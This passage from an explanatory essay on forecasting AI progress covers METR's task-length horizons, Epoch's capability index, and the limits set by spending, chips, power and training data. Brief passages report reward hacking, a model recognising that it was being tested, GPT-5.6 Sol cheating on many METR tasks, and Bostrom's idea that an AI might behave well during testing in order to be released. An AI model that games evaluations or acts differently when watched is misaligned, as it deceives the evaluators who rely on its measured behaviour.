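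Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, argued in a 2016 essay that researchers might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI. A large neural network might reproduce the quick judgements people make without reflection. Developers could add simple mechanisms for memory and attention, then train the system with some combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. He claimed only that this was possible, but if it was, researchers could already study the methods that advanced AI would use, and the problems they found would probably still matter later.

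His sketch fits today's reasoning models fairly well, with their written steps serving as a kind of memory. It is not yet clear whether these methods are enough for everything people can do.

The opposing case is that new methods will break the continuity. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that progress in algorithms can make a trend line irrelevant, and the loss did become a less reliable guide to capability with reasoning models. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce many fundamental advances in base-model training as soon as 2027. A researcher who studied only the systems of 2016 also could not have observed a model recognising that it was being tested.

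However, a new method does not necessarily remove an old fault. The transformer arrived a year after Christiano's essay, and neither it nor reasoning models ended reward hacking. Any system that learns to maximise a score may exploit a difference between the score and what people want, whatever its design. People do this too, for example when teachers prepare pupils for an exam and neglect the subject. There is less reason to expect that tiny changes to pictures will still fool AI systems in 2050. Human vision copes with such changes much better than the best networks do, which shows that a more robust design is possible.

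### Which of these did anyone predict?

It is fairer to judge what older systems foretold by faults that people chose beforehand, because anyone looking back can pick out the few properties that happened to last. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, rewarded researchers for finding tasks on which larger models did worse. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested models trained with more compute on the eleven winning tasks. Performance kept getting worse on only four. On six, including Hindsight Neglect, it began to improve again, so most of these apparently growing faults had reversed within about a year.

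The properties in this section have a better record, but not all of them were predicted. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before it knew the result. Amodei and colleagues published their warning about reward hacking before the boat-racing example and nine years before METR's tests of o3, and they correctly expected the problem to spread to more complex systems. Szegedy and colleagues did not forecast how long the weakness of image classifiers would last, but they had reason to think it was more than a quirk of one network, because the same pictures fooled several.

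Test recognition was also predicted, but from an argument about goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI with harmful aims might behave well during testing so that people would release it. He gave no date. There was a small precedent in an experiment on digital evolution, where the biologist Charles Ofria removed any program that copied itself too fast in a separate test environment, and the programs evolved to stop copying themselves there. Few people would have taken that result as a forecast about chatbots.

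## METR's measure of task length

A language model's loss doesn't show which tasks the next model will be able to do, so METR measures performance on tasks directly. It times skilled people on each task and finds the task length at which an AI system starts to fail more often than it succeeds. This length, called the 50% time horizon, rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Many forecasts of AI now start from this trend. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the trend cannot support these forecasts.

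### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses expert estimates where it has no reliable timings.

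An AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools) then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review those in which the agent may have cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much like the one for benchmark scores, but with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. We can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

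where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those figures imply a *k* of about 0.58. With that *k*, the curve gives a 63% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 33% chance on a sixteen-hour one.

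A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent may do much better on some than on others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

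The time a person needs to complete a task is a good predictor of whether an AI agent will succeed at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to carry out many steps in sequence. Longer tasks usually have more steps, and therefore more chances for error.

### From four minutes to more than METR can measure

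The table gives 50% horizons for some of the leading models. The figures for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released or measured | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | — |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | — |
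| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first set of tasks) | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours | depends on how METR scores cheating |

The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model cannot do, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people sixteen hours or more. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that figures above sixteen hours are unreliable.

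GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many tasks, so its measured horizon depends on how those runs are scored. It is about 11 hours if they count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Counting them as failures is reasonable for judging whether the model did what people asked, but the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible.

### What ten years does to a small disagreement

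METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. The next table projects each rate forward from a horizon of twelve hours, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

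| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 3.3 times | 145,000 times | 870 working years |
| Four months | 8 times | 1.07 billion times | 6 million working years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 2.3 trillion times | 14 billion working years |

After one year, the forecasts are 39, 96 and 206 hours, close enough that a forecaster could still treat them as a range. After ten years, the highest forecast is about 16 million times the lowest.

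Even the lowest figure has no clear meaning. METR counts a piece of work as one task only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. Nobody works on a single task for 870 years, and organisations divide up projects that take thousands of working years. METR could not time a person on an 870-year task or check whether an AI had completed it.

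If the trend continued, task length would reach the limit of METR's measure, a full human career, well before 2050. A forty-year career is about 80,000 working hours, fewer than thirteen doublings from a twelve-hour horizon. Starting in February 2026, those doublings would take until 2033 at the seven-month rate, 2030 at the four-month rate and 2029 at the 89-day rate. A forecast for 2050 therefore cannot rely on extending the trend line alone. It also depends on whether the trend stops before reaching that length and, if not, on what a system can do once human working time no longer limits it.

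The shape of the trend is uncertain too. METR found that exponential growth fitted the early data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it points out that the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and that small changes in the data can then give wildly different ceilings. The rate could also rise if AI speeds up AI research, as METR concluded it had at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

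Short-term forecasts from the trend can also miss. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, which allowed for growth a little faster than the long-run trend. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already at about twelve hours. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from there to about 34 hours by the end of December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take the twelve hours literally, but she concludes that her forecast was much too low.

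### The ECI and Epoch's eight curves

Other measures can show whether the apparent acceleration is peculiar to METR's tasks. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The index also uses the logistic curve, with an extra number for how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates these numbers, the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from the available results. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models haven't taken exactly the same tests, as long as enough other results connect them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, so a model at 150 is not 15% more able than one at 130.

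Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate of progress as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own estimate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to the four-month figure.

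Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line. Others allowed a break in the line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, or different kinds of steady acceleration. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

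A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. So Epoch fitted each curve to only the earlier results, compared its predictions with the results of the following months, then added the next result and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-breaking models or only the main releases of large companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

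Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, and reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and does not let them use outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

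The three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Even within programming and mathematics, several of the accelerating curves did almost as well as the pair of lines, and the curves and lines lead to different forecasts. Progress may now continue at a steady rate if reasoning models caused a single change of pace, but it will keep getting faster if the hyperbola is right. Six-month predictions cannot show which of these patterns a forecaster should extend to 2050.

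### Did METR's ruler change?

Some of the change from 109 to 89 days may come from the change in tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new task sets. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old set, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one, which is about 1.2 doublings. Dividing 109 days by 1.2 gives about 90, so this difference between the sets could account for nearly all of the apparent speed-up. With only seven models, though, the true difference could be almost zero or nearly twice as large. METR said that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

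This shows why forecasters should not treat 89 days as a precise constant. Progress has still been faster since 2024, because 109 days is about half of seven months. Costa found that 73% of the quantitative results in his collection of forecasting evidence came from METR's programme, so any mistake in its method could affect most of them at once.

The human times are another source of error. Witkin objects that METR relied on a small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error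 that multiplies all the human times by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

A distant forecast depends most on how fast task length grows. At a four-month doubling time, a 2.3-fold error in the measured task lengths would shift the forecast by about five months, while a 10% error in the doubling time would change the ten-year forecast about sevenfold. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, whose quick times would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and so bias the growth rate.

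### Half the time is not very often

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a system is reliable, and he considers reliability the main problem with generative AI. He adds that the graph covers only software and that tools such as code interpreters may account for much of the recent progress. Users get these tools too, so the last point matters more for how long the trend can continue than for what the systems can do.

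METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, and it expects the same at higher levels. It does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. If we extend the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99%, the horizon is about seven seconds, far below the length of the tasks that mainly determine the curve's shape. Taken at face value, that horizon would need twelve more doublings to reach a working day. If *k* stays the same, this would take four years at the four-month rate and seven at the original rate.

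How much reliability matters depends on how hard the results are to check. A verified proof is valuable no matter how many attempts failed, while a self-driving car has to work nearly every time.

The measure is limited to software, but METR says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a twelve-hour horizon for programming may therefore have a horizon of only minutes in some other kind of work.

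### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are also neater than most jobs. They have clear instructions and measures of success, they involve no other people, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole work. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

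Naam compares METR's trend with what AI companies have published about their own research. By his calculation, AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous and impossible tasks. Horizons inferred from the ECI would be 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would imply.

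OpenAI's own summary, in *Research acceleration* (2026), sounds far more positive. It emphasises that agents now complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two accounts are compatible, as we can see if we place each group of OpenAI's tasks at its middle length and draw a curve of METR's type through the figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
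| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months, which means it would take about a year and a half to double. The agents got much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones. If this pattern holds, *k* is falling, and METR's expectation that all the horizons will grow together is wrong for this kind of work.

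Two success rates a month are weak evidence for such a conclusion, and the 80% figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. According to the Russian report, OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the figures understate how much the agents have improved. Impossible tasks would also keep the 80% horizon low, since no model could complete them, however much it improved.

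Part of the gap in level comes from how METR times people. Its contractors are new to each task, while an OpenAI researcher knows the project and may finish the same work up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold. Even the full 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, which would barely change a forecast for 2050. The slower growth he found would change it much more if it lasted, but so far he has only a few months of data.

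The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

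METR has tried measuring research in dollars instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better value only on budgets below that. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and it gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run. The models started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains had already been made. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

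### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran an experiment to test whether AI helps people with real programming work. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long. The developers estimated how long each task would take, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Any general optimism in the estimates should therefore have affected both groups of tasks equally.

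The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed that it had made them 20% faster.

METR checked several other explanations for the slowdown. Developers might have tried harder without AI to prove a point, but the slowdown didn't fade as the novelty wore off. Developers used AI in 84% of the screen recordings from tasks that allowed it. The few unfinished tasks were split equally between the two groups. Some developers may have used AI too much, since those who said they were working as normal lost less time, but even they didn't save any.

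Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Evidently, an hour on METR's tasks did not mean an hour saved on a large project that the developer knew well. The horizon also leaves out the time spent checking and correcting the AI's work.

The result soon became out of date as a description of AI tools. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where it helped most.

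### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR reported in its *February 2026 progress report* that models could already do nearly everything in its enlarged set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

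The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

The models have also improved at designing tests. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". But these ratings have no unit like the hour, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

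## How long spending, computing power and data can keep growing

METR's four-month doubling time comes from years in which AI developers kept multiplying their resources. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The scaling laws help explain this growth, because each time developers cut a model's avoidable error by the same proportion, they need several times as much computation as for the previous cut. Steady progress by this route needs exponentially growing inputs, and nobody can multiply spending every year until 2050. A forecaster who extends today's trends that far has to consider when that growth will slow and how much progress would continue without it.

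### The inputs in 2026

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Epoch counts AI chips in "H100 equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Input | Growth per year | Recent level |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times | More than 15 million H100 equivalents installed by January 2026 |
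| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | At least 700,000 H100 equivalents |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | About 1 gigawatt |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 1.8 times | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 |

The rates for data centres come from Epoch AI and its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* is the source for Anthropic's spending, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* for the number of installed chips, and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) for the companies' plans.

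Growth in chip sales has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips because developers have run them for longer, used less precise arithmetic and taken a larger share of the chips. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it by about 2028. Growth in their use must therefore fall towards that of chip production within a few years, unless production grows faster.

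### When spending would equal world output

The *Financial Times* counted about $410 billion of capital spending by the four companies in 2025 and $725 billion of plans for 2026, an increase of 77%. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would equal this year's world output after

ln(126,300 / 725) / ln(725 / 410) ≈ 9 years.

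Growth in world output postpones the date by less than a year. The IMF projects output of $158.4 trillion in 2031, which implies growth of about 4.6% a year before adjusting for inflation. The limit on spending is far lower than total world output. The table shows roughly when the four companies' spending would reach various shares of world output if it kept growing at this year's rate, or at 23% a year, the recent growth rate of large technology companies' cash from operations.

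| Share of world output | Spending grows 77% a year | Spending grows 23% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2027 | 2029 |
| 5% | 2030 | 2039 |
| 10% | 2031 | 2044 |
| 100% | 2036 | 2058 |

The share in 2026 is about 0.6%. Whatever the maximum share turns out to be, the present rate of growth is very unlikely to last past the early 2030s.

The companies have already used up their easiest source of money, because together they now spend more than their operations bring in. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, and extrapolated that it would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This is roughly what happened. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays *Financial Times* figures, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion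 that quarter. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, less than half the size of their shortfall.

The companies can still borrow or sell shares. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion, and Epoch's study of Anthropic's finances suggests that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But investors are less patient than they were. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be a record but an increase of only about 37%, half this year's rate. The IMF also assumes in its October forecast that the boom in AI demand will moderate (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

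### Epoch's study of the limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It dealt mainly with technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay for that growth. The table gives the largest training run that each constraint would allow. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

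| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

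Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch expected electric power to become the limit first, and then chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a Meta model that trained on 16,000 H100 chips and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Few power stations are that large, but Epoch estimated that supplying the power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. The main difficulty is time, since new gas or solar plants on this scale take three to five years to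 arrange.

Delays also limit the size of a training run that must finish within nine months, although this limit is well above the others. A developer trains a model on one batch of text after another and adjusts the parameters after each. Every batch has to pass through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and on large clusters this takes at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer, however many chips share the work. Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they improve the model little more per step.

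Training compute has kept to Epoch's trend so far. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4, released that month. At the same pace, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would come in late 2029. Power has also kept up. The largest site now draws about a gigawatt, and if that maximum keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 6 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The supply of chips looks sufficient too. If the world's stock grows 2.5 times a year, it will reach nearly 600 million H100 equivalents by January 2030, and Epoch's central estimate for training was 100 million.

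Computing power is still in short supply. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief says demand still exceeds supply. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Training also uses the same machines as serving customers, so a company whose product sells well may have less computing power left for its next model. Epoch AI has estimated that AI's power demand divides about equally between training, experiments and running models for users.

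Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from 2025, again found that the growth could continue to 2030. It considered the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend to be a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. It did not express the same confidence about the decades after 2030, and the spending figures suggest that such confidence would be unwarranted.

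### Running out of text

Developers have less control over the supply of human-written text than over the supply of electricity. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that language models would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as good for training as books and other selected sources, and because models can usefully be trained on the same text several times.

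Epoch's study of limits shows how to calculate such a date. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds about 500 trillion, or over 30 times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size should grow in proportion to the data, so training on the whole indexed web would take about 30 × 30 = 900 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that amount in about five years, around 2029.

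The estimate of 500 trillion is uncertain, and the true figure could be as low as 100 trillion or, with private text, as high as 3,000 trillion. By the same calculation, the text would be used up in 2027 at the low figure and in 2032 at the high one. The high figure is thirty times the low one but adds only five years, because exponential growth uses up even a very large stock quickly.

Developers have responded in part by having models produce their own training data, called synthetic data. This can work when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a model writes many solutions to a programming problem, the developer runs them all and keeps the ones that pass, and the next model learns from those. Epoch made a speculative estimate that producing enough good synthetic text for a large model would take about as much compute as training it, which would double the total. The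 ratio was much higher for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, which used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network.

Models that learn mostly from other models' output may get worse, or stop improving, if nobody filters out the errors. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this risk because it requires problems and a way to score the model's attempts, not finished examples. Both methods work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The shortage of text has therefore not stopped progress, but it has probably shifted it towards work that computers can check. The steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's base models in 2026 suggests that training on ordinary text has not ended either.

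### Claims that progress had hit a wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are only observed patterns that might stop holding at any time, and that larger networks would remain unreliable. He wanted researchers to combine networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit operations on symbols that ordinary computer programs carry out.

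Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark came three months later, and GPT-4 followed within about a year. The title was wrong as a forecast. Marcus now replies that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters, a point he included in his objection to METR's graph. A language model that writes and runs a program resembles the combination he recommended, and reliability is still a problem. But anyone who read the essay in 2022 as a reason to expect little from the next few years of AI would have been badly mistaken.

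Similar claims came from inside the industry in late 2024, when the press reported that the newest, larger models had improved less than their developers hoped. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from that time, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, who told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. The essay calls it premature to declare model scaling dead.

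OpenAI's later figures partly support the reports, because its base models' loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But it was a mistake to infer that AI as a whole would slow down. Todd points out that, according to Epoch, capabilities began improving faster in early 2024, before most of these reports appeared. Reasoning models soon accounted for much of that faster trend, and then the loss began to fall again too.

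*A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025, deserves more credit than most such forecasts because its predictions can be checked. It predicted that larger models would bring subtle improvements, that reinforcement learning would help little outside tasks that are easy to verify, and that reports of AI producing innovations would turn out to be misleading. The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 count against the last prediction, although outsiders have not checked them all. METR's results on work that needs judgement suggest that the prediction about reinforcement learning has held up better. The essay also predicted that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, so it did not conclude that AI would stay limited for long.

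### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord makes a more specific argument about the methods that replaced simple growth in model size. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Part of Ord's argument is that reinforcement learning began as a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. He estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased the compute for it about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total. If the rest of training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning grows from a millionth of a unit to 1, the total rises from about 1 to 2. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total from 2 to 11, so developers can no longer scale it up with so little effect on the total. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poorer returns on extra compute than ordinary training does.

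Ord also thinks that most of the recent gains from reasoning models come from letting them compute for longer on each task. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning adds a cost every time a model is used. On the first ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 used 172 times as much computation for a gain of about 12 points. Ord told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the era in which everyone has the same AI is over, because the best answers now cost far more. He suspects that the cost of AI agents is growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. METR's time horizon ignores cost, so it could keep rising for a while without reflecting that growth in cost.

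Epoch's figures on the cost of running models weaken part of this argument. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, it would take about two years and four months for an answer that needs 172 times as much computation to cost no more than the original. The ARC-AGI results fit this pattern. A year after the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 Pro beat its score at less than a tenth of the cost. Epoch also finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

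Ord can reply that falling prices for old abilities don't make new ones affordable. The first system to do something is expensive, as GPT-6 Astra was on ARC-AGI-3. High costs may well slow the arrival of new abilities from 2027, and the limited supply of chips suggests a similar date. But a delay of two or three years before a new ability becomes affordable matters little to a forecast that reaches to 2050.

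### More from the same computing power

Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and partly because algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance that developers get from a given amount of computation, and better network designs, cleaner data and better training methods all raise it. A new method that reaches the same loss with a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Researchers call the product of actual computation and efficiency "effective compute".

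Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* combines a gain of about 3 times a year from algorithms with 1.4 times from better hardware. At those rates, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI spending stopped rising as a share of the economy.

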